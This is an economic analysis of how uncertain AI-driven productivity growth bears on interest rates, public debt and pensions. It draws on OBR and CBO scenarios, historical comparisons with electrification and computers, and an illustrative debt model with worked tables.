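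Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, looked for the cause of the rise in the neutral rate. They took four daily estimates of the rate, derived from bond prices, and added up the changes over the three days around each major news item. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI news. Federal budget news accounted for about 20% of the overall rise, a figure they consider generous. Meetings of the Fed's interest-rate committee explained none of it, and they call the rise a puzzle.

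Their method works best when information arrives on a known date. Investors may have learned about the scale of AI investment gradually, from company accounts and building sites, and the method would miss a rise in rates spread over hundreds of ordinary days. The study does make it hard to attribute the increase to excitement about new models. But its data and those of Andrews and Farboodi end in 2025, so neither can explain the high yields of September 2026. Inflation, energy prices, deficits and AI investment are all plausible causes, and we cannot tell from the yield alone how much each contributed.

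### How quickly higher rates reach the budget

How quickly higher rates reach the budget depends on when old bonds fall due. Suppose a government's debt is all in 12-year bonds, sold at a steady pace so that one-twelfth matures each year. The average bond then has about six years left. If market rates rise by one percentage point and stay there, the average rate on the debt rises by only 0.08 percentage points in the first year and 0.42 after five years.

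The average maturity can be misleading, however, because two governments with the same average can have very different amounts of debt falling due soon:

| Debt structure | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 12-year bonds (average six years left) | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| A quarter in bills of up to a year, the rest in bonds of nearly 16 years (average also six years) | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
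| All 24-year bonds (average 12 years left) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

*Percentage points added to the average interest rate by a lasting one-point rise in market rates. Each government replaces maturing debt with debt of the same kind and borrows nothing extra.*

In its first year, the United States resembles the second case. Basu reports that the Treasury has to refinance $9.7 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year, about 30% of the $32 trillion it owes to outside lenders. Refinancing does not use up new savings, since the old lenders get their money back, but the Treasury has to pay current rates on the new debt. The $2.1 trillion deficit brings the total borrowed at new rates to almost $12 trillion within a year. A one-percentage-point rise in rates would add about $118 billion to annual interest on that amount, or nearly 0.4% of GDP.

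A government may have little protection against rising interest rates. In Britain, the average rate on government debt was around 1¾% from 2012 to 2019, fell to about half a percent during the pandemic, and reached 4½% in 2025. Debt whose interest follows inflation or the central bank's rate becomes more expensive almost as soon as either rises, whatever its maturity.

Fixed-rate bonds therefore help most when the wait for growth is short. A government financed entirely by 24-year bonds would pay little extra during a five-year delay, but after ten years it would be paying more than two-fifths of the increase in rates. Long bonds also have a drawback. If a government locks in high rates because investors expect an AI boom, it keeps paying those rates until the bonds mature, even if the boom does not come.

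### When the debt itself raises rates

If growth comes late, debt rises in the meantime, which can raise interest rates further. The OBR estimates this effect with a model it developed with the Treasury, in which people of different ages decide how much to work and save. Their savings finance either government bonds or private investment. As the government borrows more, companies have less to invest, and interest rates rise until households save more.

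The OBR ran the model for two levels of debt in 2075-76 and compared each with a Britain whose debt stayed at 95% of GDP:

| Debt in 2075-76 | Rise in the real interest rate | Resulting r minus g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300% of GDP (baseline) | 2.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 540% of GDP (planned surplus never achieved, regular economic shocks) | 5.5 points | 6.0 points |

In the second case, the government pays an average rate of 9.6% instead of 4.1%. Each extra point of debt also raises the interest rate slightly more, by 0.012 points compared with 0.011 in the first case.

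High debt also slows growth. With debt at 300% of GDP, the shortage of private investment leaves productivity 7% lower and GDP per person 14% lower than with stable debt. The OBR's debt projections leave out these losses, so the path to 300% is too optimistic in that respect.

The result depends on the OBR's assumption that British savings alone determine the interest rate. Many models of small, open economies assume that a country can borrow at a fixed world rate, so its own debt does not affect the rate. The OBR did not assume this because other rich countries' debts are rising too, which may push up rates everywhere. It also expects British pension funds to buy fewer government bonds, leaving more for foreign investors, who may be quicker to demand a higher yield.

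Debt has a much smaller effect on interest rates over a single decade. CBO expects US debt to rise by 19 percentage points of GDP between 2026 and 2036, which by Swagel's rule of thumb would add about 0.3 points to long-term rates. An extra point of expected growth would add about half a point if θ is close to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's average estimate, and a full point if CBO's assumption is right. During a ten-year wait for growth, investors confident enough in AI to expect that extra point would therefore raise the US government's borrowing costs more than its rising debt would.

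## What does a long delay cost?

A government that waits ten years for AI to raise growth misses ten years of extra income and may also pay more interest. The illustrative country gives a rough size for each cost. It starts with debt of 100% of GDP, interest and growth rates of 4% each, and a primary deficit of 2% of GDP. AI eventually raises its growth rate to 5%.

Suppose first that the interest rate stays at 4%. For ten years growth is also 4%, so the two cancel, and primary deficits of 2 points a year raise debt from 100% to 120% of GDP. Then growth rises to 5%, and the old debt shrinks by just under 1% a year relative to GDP, because 1.04/1.05 is 0.9905. In year 11 the old debt falls from 120% to 118.9%, and new borrowing brings the total to 120.9%. Repeating this calculation gives 128% after 20 years. Debt would have been 119% if growth had risen at once, and 140% if it had never risen.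 Late growth therefore prevents 12 of the 21 points of debt that prompt growth would have prevented. This is more than half because an extra point of growth takes more off a debt of 120% than off a debt of 100%.

Now suppose lenders expect the boom and raise the interest rate to 5% at the start. In the first year the old debt grows from 100% to 100.96% of GDP (1.05/1.04), and the primary deficit raises it to 102.96%. After ten years debt is 131% of GDP. When growth reaches 5%, interest and growth cancel out again, and the deficits add 20 more points in the second decade. Debt ends at 151%, higher than if AI had never affected growth or interest rates.

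| When growth rises by one point | Interest rate unchanged | Rate up half a point at once | Rate up one point at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At once | 119% | 129% | 140% |
| After ten years | 128% | 139% | 151% |
| Never | 140% | 152% | 165% |

*Debt after 20 years as a percentage of GDP.*

The middle column is close to what Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's estimates imply for an extra percentage point of expected growth. In that column, a ten-year delay leaves debt at 139%, almost exactly what it would have been without an AI boom, because the higher interest in the first decade offsets nearly all the savings from growth in the second.

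These figures overstate how quickly interest costs rise, because they apply the new rate to the whole debt from the first year. For a country that borrowed only through 12-year bonds, a one-point rise in market rates would leave debt at about 145% if growth came after ten years and 158% if it never came, instead of 151% and 165%. But fixing the primary deficit at 2% of GDP understates the cost of delay. Most of the improvement in Dynan and colleagues' scenarios came from spending growing more slowly than the economy, and a delay would postpone that too.

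### How long electricity and computers took

Ten years would be a short wait by historical standards. In his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David compared the slow productivity gains from computers with those from electricity. In the history website HNN's retelling, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient.

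David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measured the delay in American factories. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

In older factories, steam or water power turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. At first many owners kept this equipment and added electric motors, each driving a group of machines. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Firms could then lay out a factory on a single floor in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the whole plant. But this usually required a new building, and scrapping an old one that still worked was unprofitable. Electricity from large regional utilities became much cheaper from about 1914, and conditions for investment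 were good in the 1920s. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the productivity surge. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made labour scarce, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This pushed firms to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. The surge was also much weaker outside manufacturing, which matters for public finances because tax revenue depends on the whole economy. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76% in manufacturing but by 22%, or about 2% a year, in the private economy as a whole.

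Computers were also slow to raise productivity growth. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessors. If AI took half as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, productivity growth would pick up around 2035.

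### The productivity J-curve

Part of such a delay may be a measurement error. Before firms benefit from a new technology, they have to do work such as training staff and redesigning how they operate. This work is an investment, but national accounts record little of it (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018, *The Productivity J-Curve*).

A firm with 100 workers might move ten of them from serving customers to reorganising the business around AI. Sales fall by about a tenth and the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops, even though the ten workers are building something valuable. Some years later they return to their old jobs, and the reorganisation lifts sales well above their original level. Measured productivity then rises too fast, because statisticians attribute the whole gain to greater efficiency when part of it is the return on the earlier investment. Over time,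 the error dips and then rises in a J shape. It disappears once the unmeasured investment settles at a steady rate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If a firm's market value rises by more than it has spent on equipment and buildings, they attribute the difference to assets that the accounts leave out. In a revised version of their paper, they estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. Software accounted for more of the effect than hardware, and AI's contribution was small but growing. The method is harder to trust during an AI boom, because it would count overpriced shares as hidden capital.

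Some firms that adopted AI early show the pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on software development, cites Census Bureau data in which industrial users of AI had production disruptions at first, and most later improved.

The J-curve doesn't help a finance ministry much, though. Governments tax recorded incomes, and firms can usually deduct the cost of training and reorganisation from their profits straight away. Even if AI is already improving firms in ways the statistics miss, most of the extra revenue will come later, when sales rise. Weak productivity figures cannot show that a J-curve is under way, because they would look just as weak if AI never raised growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this rival explanation for the slow growth before 2018.

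### Could AI be faster?

The best reason to expect a shorter delay is that AI needs no new factories. Most firms can use it through the computers and internet connections they already have, and they are adopting it quickly. The share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Census Bureau survey figures charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated from the same survey that the share among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October. By comparison, electricity took about four decades from the first generating stations to supply half the power in American factories.

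Other sources give higher numbers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025, when only about 18% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Some employees probably started using AI before their employers did. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payments data and reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. The gap between that figure and the Census figure suggests that the businesses in the payments data are not typical.

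Firms' use of AI is mostly shallow so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Their firms used AI in 69% of cases, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years. That is a little under half a point a year, roughly the size of the smaller boost in the fiscal studies. A gain of that size across the economy would count as the on-time case. However, executives' impressions may run ahead of results. In a survey of US firms, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that measured gains lagged behind those that executives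 perceived.

According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, grew by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, against an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. Across the whole economy, it grew by 2.2%, against an average of 1.2%.

The sector has 1.8% of US jobs, but each worker produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. Its extra 6 points of growth would explain about 0.4 points of the 1-point pick-up in the whole economy. This could be an early effect of AI, or it could mean that companies have filled data centres with expensive chips and need few people to run them, which raises output per worker without making the rest of the economy more efficient.

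In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had a small effect on national productivity, and that the recent pick-up in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely, partly because AI already seems to be speeding up research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues agree that generative AI has the features of earlier technologies that transformed the economy, but point out that economies took a long time to absorb those technologies.

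AI is spreading faster than electricity did, but it is much less clear that firms are reorganising any faster, and reorganisation produced the productivity gains of the 1920s. An executive who uses a chatbot for an hour and a half a week is more like a factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old shafts than one who reorganised the factory. Britain's official baseline projection already assumes a gradual effect. The OBR projects that annual TFP growth will rise from 0.8% to 1.0% over the ten years after 2030-31, partly because AI's contribution grows and partly because the damage from Brexit fades.

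### What governments pay while they wait

Some of the costs of AI arrive years before the growth. *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the credit rating agency Moody's warned governments not to treat AI as an "immediate fiscal windfall". The warning is about timing, since Moody's expects AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.5% a year across 106 countries.

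Spending that governments label as AI is small, often less than 1% of GDP. The larger amounts go to infrastructure. Data centres need new power lines, water systems and network connections, and the International Energy Agency expects their electricity demand to more than double by 2030. According to Moody's, China's state grid companies are spending 5 trillion yuan (4% of GDP) on an expansion for AI and data centres. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has announced a $20 billion project (9% of GDP). South Korea spends 0.4% of GDP on AI directly, but its new sovereign wealth fund plans to invest 5.7% of GDP over five years, almost all of it in AI, chips and other advanced industries.

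Much of this money is outside the annual budget because state companies and investment funds borrow or spend it, but the government still bears some of the financial risk. If the data centres are not built, or do not pay for the power lines built to serve them, a state-owned grid company loses money and may need a rescue. The loss would rarely be total, since homes, factories and electric cars can use the same grid. In countries where private companies build most of the infrastructure, customers and shareholders bear more of the risk than taxpayers.

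Support for displaced workers is a more direct cost. The IMF estimates that AI could affect about 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies. Those jobs will not necessarily disappear, but when workers are displaced, governments pay for retraining and unemployment benefits right away while collecting less payroll tax. Moody's warns that the lost tax on labour could cancel or exceed the other revenue that AI brings in. It also mentions that AI could help tax authorities catch evasion, a benefit that might come early and be worth up to 1.3% of GDP in countries where enforcement is weak.

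The building boom also adds to inflation. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has driven up the prices of memory chips and other equipment, and that these increases, together with higher software prices, have raised overall US inflation and with it the cost of inflation-linked government bonds.

If such costs were 0.5% of GDP a year for ten years, the illustrative country's debt after 20 years would be about 133% of GDP instead of 128% if growth arrives late, and 145% instead of 140% if it never arrives. Moody's describes the choice as one between taking more fiscal risk now and joining the AI economy later. A country that refuses to build may avoid those 5 points of debt but wait longer for growth.

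### Why a later adjustment has to be larger

A government can also raise taxes or cut spending while it waits. The OBR has calculated what delaying this would cost Britain, using the *fiscal gap*, the lasting change in the primary balance that would bring the debt ratio to a chosen level by a chosen date. Here the target is 95% of GDP in 2075-76, about the ratio expected in 2030-31.

If Britain acts immediately, in 2031-32, it has to improve its primary balance permanently by 3.8% of GDP. That is about as much as the government spends on education, and it comes on top of the improvement of 2.9% of GDP already planned for the years to 2030-31. If Britain spreads the adjustment evenly, it needs a further improvement of 1.5% of GDP every ten years, and the total reaches 7.3% by the end. If it waits until 2052-53 and makes the whole adjustment at once, it needs around 8%, which is nearly the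 entire health budget or two-thirds of income tax revenue.

The required adjustment grows with delay mainly because fewer years remain to make it. In the illustrative country, with interest and growth both at 4%, a government that wants debt of 100% of GDP after 20 years can eliminate its primary deficit of 2% of GDP today. If it waits ten years, debt will reach 120%. It then has to move from a 2% deficit to a 2% surplus for ten years to return debt to 100%, which doubles the adjustment to 4% of GDP. Delay increases the adjustment somewhat more when the interest rate is above the growth rate. With interest at 5%, the adjustment is 3.0% of GDP at the start and 6.2% after ten years.

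The same logic explains the OBR's numbers. An adjustment in 2052-53 has 24 years to work instead of 45, which alone raises the annual adjustment needed from 3.8% to about 7.1% of GDP. Interest on the debt built up in the meantime explains most of the remaining increase. Because the baseline for the mid-2050s has a primary deficit of about 3% of GDP, an adjustment of 8% means a primary surplus of about 5%, more than three times the one planned for 2030-31.

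The doubling depends heavily on the target, however. If the government in the illustrative country waited ten years and then accepted debt of 120% of GDP, it would only have to eliminate the same 2% deficit as before. With an interest rate of 5%, debt would have reached 131% by then, but even so, holding it there would take an adjustment of 3.3% of GDP, only slightly more than the 3.0% needed at the start. The delay would leave the country with permanently higher debt, larger interest payments and less room to borrow in a crisis. Later taxpayers would also be richer. In the OBR's baseline, GDP per person grows by about 1.5% a year, so by 2052-53 it is more than a third higher than in 2031-32.

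However, the OBR's calculation leaves out the effect of debt on interest rates, which would make waiting more expensive. It also leaves out the chance that investors lose confidence while debt is still rising, in which case the government would not choose when to adjust.

Faster growth would reduce the British gap but not close it. In the OBR's high-productivity scenario, the immediate adjustment falls from 3.8% to 1.8% of GDP, provided governments don't spend all the proceeds.

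## What happens if the growth never comes?

Growth can disappoint slowly or suddenly. In the slow version, firms adopt AI but productivity keeps growing about as slowly as it has since 2008. In the sudden version, investors decide that AI companies will never earn enough to justify their share prices. Share prices then fall and data centre construction stops. Either can happen without the other. Share prices could stay high for years while productivity stagnates, and a crash could come a few years before the technology pays off. Slow growth costs a government little in any one year, but the losses build up for decades. A crash cuts tax revenue almost at once, though part of it later returns.

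### Decades of slow growth in Britain

In the OBR's low-productivity scenario, total factor productivity grows by 0.2% a year, its average since the financial crisis, instead of the baseline's 1.0%. Firms also invest less when the economy grows more slowly, which widens the shortfall in productivity growth from 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points. Debt rises almost two and a half times as fast as in the baseline, which implies that it reaches roughly 600% of GDP in 2075-76 instead of 300%. To hold debt at 95% of GDP, the government would have to improve its primary balance by 8.6% of GDP in 2031-32 and maintain that improvement, compared with 3.8% in the baseline.

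Most of the damage comes from the OBR's assumption about spending. As in its high-productivity scenario, pay, pensions and benefits follow earnings, but most other spending stays at its baseline level after inflation, as if the government kept buying what it would have bought in a richer country. Scaling from the earlier scenario suggests that GDP ends up about a third below the baseline, so this spending takes up a much larger share of it. By 2075-76, non-interest spending is higher by 16% of GDP, and the primary deficit reaches 23%.

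The OBR calls this a possible "edge case", because governments would probably restrain spending as the economy fell behind. If spending kept its baseline share of GDP, slower growth alone would add perhaps 70 to 90 percentage points to the debt ratio instead of 300, judging by the same effect in the high-productivity scenario. Keeping spending to that share would still be painful, because with GDP a third smaller it would buy a third less.

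The OBR expects AI to add 0.2 points a year to productivity growth, so a failure of AI would explain only a sixth of the 1.2-point shortfall in this scenario. If the fiscal gap grows in proportion to the shortfall, losing AI's contribution would raise the gap from 3.8% to about 4.6% of GDP. The gap would reach 8.6% only if nearly everything else that the OBR expects to improve productivity failed as well.

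Something like that happened after 2008, though perhaps less severely than the OBR thought when it designed the scenario in July 2026. The September revision to hours worked raised estimated growth in hourly productivity since 2010. If average hours now hold steady, as the OBR assumes, a repeat of the revised productivity growth would be milder than its scenario.

The OBR also modelled setbacks unrelated to AI. Based on historical and international evidence, it assumed that a major economic shock would occur every nine years, each adding about 10 percentage points to the debt ratio. It combined these shocks with the assumption that the government never achieves the primary surplus planned for 2030-31.

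| OBR scenario | Debt in 2075-76 | Fiscal gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 300% | 3.8% |
| Planned surplus never achieved | about 490% | 7.3% |
| Same, with a major shock every nine years | 540% | 8.2% |
| Low productivity | roughly 600% | 8.6% |

*Percentages of GDP. The fiscal gap is the immediate, lasting adjustment that would leave debt at 95% of GDP in 2075-76.*

Missing the planned surplus adds about 190 percentage points to the debt ratio, nearly four times as much as all the shocks together. A government that abandoned its plans because it wrongly expected AI-driven growth to make them unnecessary could therefore raise its debt ratio by more than half a century of regular crises would.

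None of these rows allows for higher interest rates. When the OBR let rates respond to debt in the scenario with shocks, it said the resulting debt path would very quickly become unsustainable. It did not combine low productivity with shocks, although a country could easily have both.

### Slow growth in the United States

CBO's estimates are less dramatic, partly because it tests a smaller shortfall over a shorter period. American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO’s Long-Term Alternative Scenarios Report* summarises CBO's 2024 estimates. If TFP grows half a percentage point a year more slowly than CBO expects, debt reaches 211% of GDP in 2054, compared with 166% in CBO's 2024 baseline. GDP is 14% lower and income per person $17,400 lower.

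The extra 45 points of debt are nearly equal to the reduction CBO expected if productivity grew half a point faster. CBO's baseline has worsened since 2024, and adding 45 points to the latest one puts debt at about 220% of GDP in 2056. Half a point is five times what CBO expects AI to add to productivity growth, so this scenario, like Britain's, describes a broader stagnation than the absence of AI gains alone would cause.

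Removing only CBO's allowance for AI from its forecast would barely change deficits over a decade. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* estimates the effect of four slightly worse economic scenarios for 2027 to 2036. Each adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to projected deficits of $24.4 trillion. In the 2024 edition, one of the four scenarios was productivity growth 0.1 percentage points a year below forecast, the same size as the allowance for AI. If CBO kept that definition, losing the whole allowance would increase deficits by 1.6% at most.

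Kevin Khang of the investment firm Vanguard estimates that US debt will reach 180% of GDP by the late 2030s if AI disappoints, instead of about 120%. Reuters' *What AI windfall?* (2026) notes that this is higher than other estimates. In Khang's bad case, growth slows and market pressure raises the government's borrowing costs.

According to CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, CBO expects debt to reach only 129% of GDP in 2040, even with almost no boost from AI. For debt to rise from 101% in 2026 to Khang's 180% in 2038, with a primary deficit of 2% of GDP, the average interest rate would have to exceed the growth rate by about 3.5 percentage points every year. In 2026 the interest rate is about 1.6 points below the growth rate. Unless the primary deficit grew much larger, debt would reach 180% by 2038 only if investors lost confidence in US debt, which would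 be a much bigger event than AI failing to raise productivity.

Other forecasters who spoke to Reuters expected less from AI. The credit rating agency S&P assumes AI will have no major effect on public finances by the end of the decade. Idanna Appio, a fund manager and former New York Fed economist, thinks lower immigration will offset whatever AI adds to US growth, though she would be much more worried without AI.

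AI-driven growth could also come to some countries and never reach others. OECD research found that AI could raise productivity in Britain about as much as in the United States, but only half as much in Italy and Japan, where adoption is lower and the industries that would benefit are smaller. Italy and Japan both have large public debts. If an AI boom elsewhere pushed up interest rates worldwide, their governments would have to pay more interest with less growth to help cover it.

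### How a crash would reach the budget

The OBR observed in November 2025 that shares in large US companies were trading at 28 times earnings. They had reached that level only two other times this century, during the internet boom and in 2021, and then fell by about 46% and 25% respectively. In October 2026 the OBR still described US valuations as elevated, while British ones were near their historical average.

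Capital gains tax would probably shrink fastest, because investors pay it only on the gain, not on a share's full value. Shares bought for £63 and sold for £100 make a gain of £37. If the sale price is 1% lower, the gain is £36, which is 2.7% less. The OBR uses that same ratio to forecast capital gains tax on financial assets. If the sale price is 35% lower, the gain is only £2. Investors can also put off selling, and the government collects nothing until they sell.

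British revenue forecasts rely increasingly on capital gains tax. The OBR expected it to bring in £22 billion in 2025-26 and £35 billion in 2030-31, mostly because of rising share prices. Between the OBR's forecasts of November 2025 and March 2026, share prices rose about 8% more than it had assumed, and this alone added £9 billion to expected revenue in 2030-31. Capital gains tax accounted for £5 billion of that. The rest came from several smaller sources, including corporation tax on life insurers, which own many shares and pay tax on the gains. The OBR warned that a fall in share prices could easily reverse the increase.

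Income tax revenue would fall too, because technology companies pay many of their employees partly in shares. In the United States, employees owe income tax on the value of the shares on the day they receive full ownership. If the price has dropped by 35%, so has that part of their taxable income. The employer can usually deduct the same amount from its profits, so a lower share price shrinks its deduction and raises its tax bill, which offsets part of the lost revenue. With employees taxed at the top rate of 37% and companies at 21%, the government loses about 16 cents for each dollar the shares fall in value.

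Corporate tax receipts could rise or fall at first. Chipmakers and construction firms lose profits when orders stop. But a company that stops building data centres also stops claiming the tax deductions that came with them. Because of these deductions, the OBR treats corporate investment as having a negative tax rate in the short term.

Losing data centre construction would cost the US government relatively little. If the 0.6% of GDP that Furman attributed to data centres and the stock market boom disappeared, federal revenue would fall by roughly 0.1% of GDP. Revenue from taxes on share gains and high incomes could fall much further. Losing as much revenue as the 1990s internet boom brought in, 2.2% of GDP a year, would nearly double the primary deficit.

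Some governments are more exposed than the US federal government. California taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, and many owners of technology shares live there, so a crash would quickly reduce its revenue. Ireland collects much of its corporation tax from a small number of American multinationals. That revenue depends more on their profits than on their share prices, so it might not fall in a crash that left established companies' profits intact.

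### The OBR's share-price scenarios

In November 2025 the OBR modelled a 35% fall in British and world share prices in 2026-27. In this scenario, households feel poorer and spend less, firms postpone investment, and GDP in 2027-28 is 0.6% below the forecast. Tax revenue that year is £27 billion lower, and capital gains tax accounts for about half of the loss. As share prices and the economy recover, the loss narrows to £13 billion in 2029-30, but higher debt interest leaves the current budget £16 billion worse off that year.

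The government would still have met its main target, with £6 billion to spare. Since then, its margin has fallen from £22 billion to £15 billion, so the same loss would now leave it about £1 billion short. A crash in 2027-28 would probably reduce the margin by more, because the economy would have a year less to recover.

The OBR also modelled a version in which world shares fall by 35% but British shares by only 15%. GDP falls almost as much as before, by 0.5%, but the damage to the budget is only about 60% as large. This suggests that a crash hurts the British budget largely through taxes on shares and other assets, and less through the weaker economy.

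Unlike the losses from a crash, the losses from slow growth increase over time. In the OBR's five-year scenario, in which productivity grows by 0.5% a year, revenue is £25 billion below forecast in 2029-30, almost twice that year's loss from the crash. The shortfall reaches £34 billion in 2030-31 and is still widening when the forecast ends.

A crash can also distort the figures that governments use as targets. Britain's second fiscal target is for the public sector's net financial liabilities, a broad measure of debt, to be falling relative to GDP in 2029-30. In the first year of the OBR's crash scenario, these liabilities rise by £209 billion, but £201 billion of that comes from a fall in the value of shares that public pension funds own. By 2029-30 share prices are recovering, which lowers the measure. The government therefore meets the target by a margin of £41 billion instead of £24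 billion, even though it has borrowed more.

The extra borrowing by 2029-30 is just over £60 billion, or about 2% of GDP. That is a fifth of what the OBR expects from a typical major shock, so the crash in this scenario is mild. A real crash could be worse if AI companies defaulted on their growing debts and banks or bond funds took the losses. If unemployment also peaked at around 7%, as in a separate OBR scenario from March 2026, borrowing would be much higher. The OBR put the increase in that scenario at an average of £20 billion a year.

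### What could limit the damage

Interest rates may fall when growth disappoints. Suppose growth in the illustrative country drops from 4% to 3%. If the interest rate stays at 4%, debt reaches 165% of GDP after 20 years. If the rate falls by half a point, debt reaches 152%. If it falls by a full point, debt reaches 140%, the same as without the slowdown. CBO's 2024 exercise is close to this last case, because interest rates are half a point lower when TFP growth is half a point lower. CBO (2026) also expects rates to stay above their average of the past decade, and one reason is faster productivity growth, which would no longer apply if the growth did not come.

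The OBR kept interest rates unchanged in its low-productivity scenario, which makes the result look worse than it would if rates fell. The OBR estimates that a fall of one percentage point in British bond yields and the central bank's rate would improve the current budget by £16 billion in 2029-30, the same amount that the share-price crash takes away.

The end of an AI boom would also free savings, workers and electricity for other uses. The five largest technology companies were expected to invest an amount in 2026 equal to more than a third of US government borrowing. If they stopped, savers would have that much more to lend to governments, house builders and other firms. The OBR reports that some commentators blame competition from AI investment, along with large deficits, for the rise in bond yields across the Group of Seven since March. The economy would probably go through a weak period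 first, because specialised chips and half-finished data centres can't be put to other uses as easily as electricians and power lines can.

Lower rates are not guaranteed, however. Lian, Presbitero and Wiriadinata found the opposite in heavily indebted countries. US yields would rise if, as Lustig and colleagues believe, investors have been counting on AI to help pay the debt. High energy prices make it harder for central banks to cut rates now, whatever happens to AI.

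Central banks could also cut interest rates too early. KfW Research's *The silent wager* (2026) warns of cuts based on productivity gains that never arrive. Cheaper borrowing encourages people and firms to spend more, and if the economy cannot produce more, prices rise. The central bank then has to raise rates again. Lawder and Cowan reported in early 2026 that AI productivity was central to the Trump administration's case for lower rates, an argument shared by the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh.

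Official forecasts offer some protection because they assume so little growth from AI. But their revenue figures also depend on AI through share prices. The OBR starts from today's prices and assumes that they rise in line with GDP, so if shares are overpriced, its revenue forecast will be too high. In March 2026 it added £9 billion for higher share prices, nearly as much as the roughly £11 billion that Britain would lose without AI's contribution to productivity growth. AI explains only some of the rise in British shares, but world markets tend to fall together, so a collapse in American technology stocks would probably wipe out most of that £9 billion.

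## How would pension systems fare?

Faster growth makes a public pension easier to afford only if pensions rise more slowly than wages. Whether they do depends on indexation rules, which differ so much between countries that the same AI boom, or the same shortfall in growth, would affect their budgets quite differently.

Most public pensions are *pay-as-you-go*: the contributions or taxes of people now at work pay for the pensions of people now retired. As a share of all wages, the cost is:

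cost = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (pensioners ÷ workers)

If the average pension is 40% of the average wage and there is one pensioner for every two workers, pensions cost 20% of wages.

Workers in a pay-as-you-go pension system earn an implicit return even though their contributions aren't invested. If the contribution rate is always 20%, each generation pays in 20% of its wages and later receives 20% of the next generation's wages. If total wages have grown by half in the meantime, pensioners get back one and a half times what they paid. The implicit return is therefore the growth rate of total wages, which is roughly wage growth per worker plus workforce growth.

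Paul Samuelson worked out the return on pay-as-you-go pensions for a growing population in 1958, and Henry Aaron extended the result to rising wages in 1966. Aaron showed that these pensions give workers a better deal than saving in a fund if the wage bill grows at a rate above the interest rate. This is close to the comparison between the interest rate and economic growth used for public debt. Countries with shrinking workforces do badly on the pension comparison because having fewer workers slows the growth of the wage bill.

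### Who pays when growth disappoints?

Take a scheme in which every pension starts at 40% of the current wage and lasts 20 years, with one pensioner for every two workers. Once a pension is in payment, it can rise with prices or with wages:

| Real wage growth | Cost if pensions rise with prices | Oldest pensions, relative to the current wage | Cost if pensions rise with wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
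| 1% a year | 18.1% | 33% | 20% |
| 2% a year | 16.5% | 27% | 20% |
| 3% a year | 15.0% | 22% | 20% |

*Costs are percentages of total wages. The third column also assumes that pensions rise with prices.*

At 2% growth, the average price-linked pension is 33% of the current wage. With half as many pensioners as workers, pensions cost 16.5% of total wages.

If pensions are linked to prices and a government plans for 2% growth but gets 1%, the cost of pensions eventually rises from 16.5% to 18.1% of wages. Three-quarters of that increase comes within ten years. People who have already retired lose nothing, because their pensions still keep up with prices. Workers pay the difference out of wages that are growing more slowly than they expected. If pensions are linked to wages instead, the cost stays at 20% of wages, but pensions also grow more slowly than expected.

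Price indexation is cheaper at every growth rate in the table, but part of the saving depends on future growth. A finance ministry that has already budgeted for the saving could face a shortfall if AI adds less to growth than expected.

### Social Security's deadline

US Social Security links new pensions to wages and later increases to prices. Employers and employees fund it mainly through a 12.4% payroll tax on earnings up to a cap ($184,500 in 2026). When the tax brought in more than benefits cost, the retirement trust fund invested the surplus in Treasury bonds, but the fund has been shrinking since 2021.

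Social Security's trustees expect its retirement fund to run out in the fourth quarter of 2032, according to the Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). Income would then cover 78% of promised benefits, and current law would not allow the programme to pay more. The separate disability fund is financially sound. If Congress merged the two, the combined fund would last until the third quarter of 2034, after which income would cover 83% of benefits. People often quote the later date, but a merger would need a new law, so the Center for Retirement Research's *Social Security's Financial Outlook* (2026) treats 2032 as the deadline for Congress to act.

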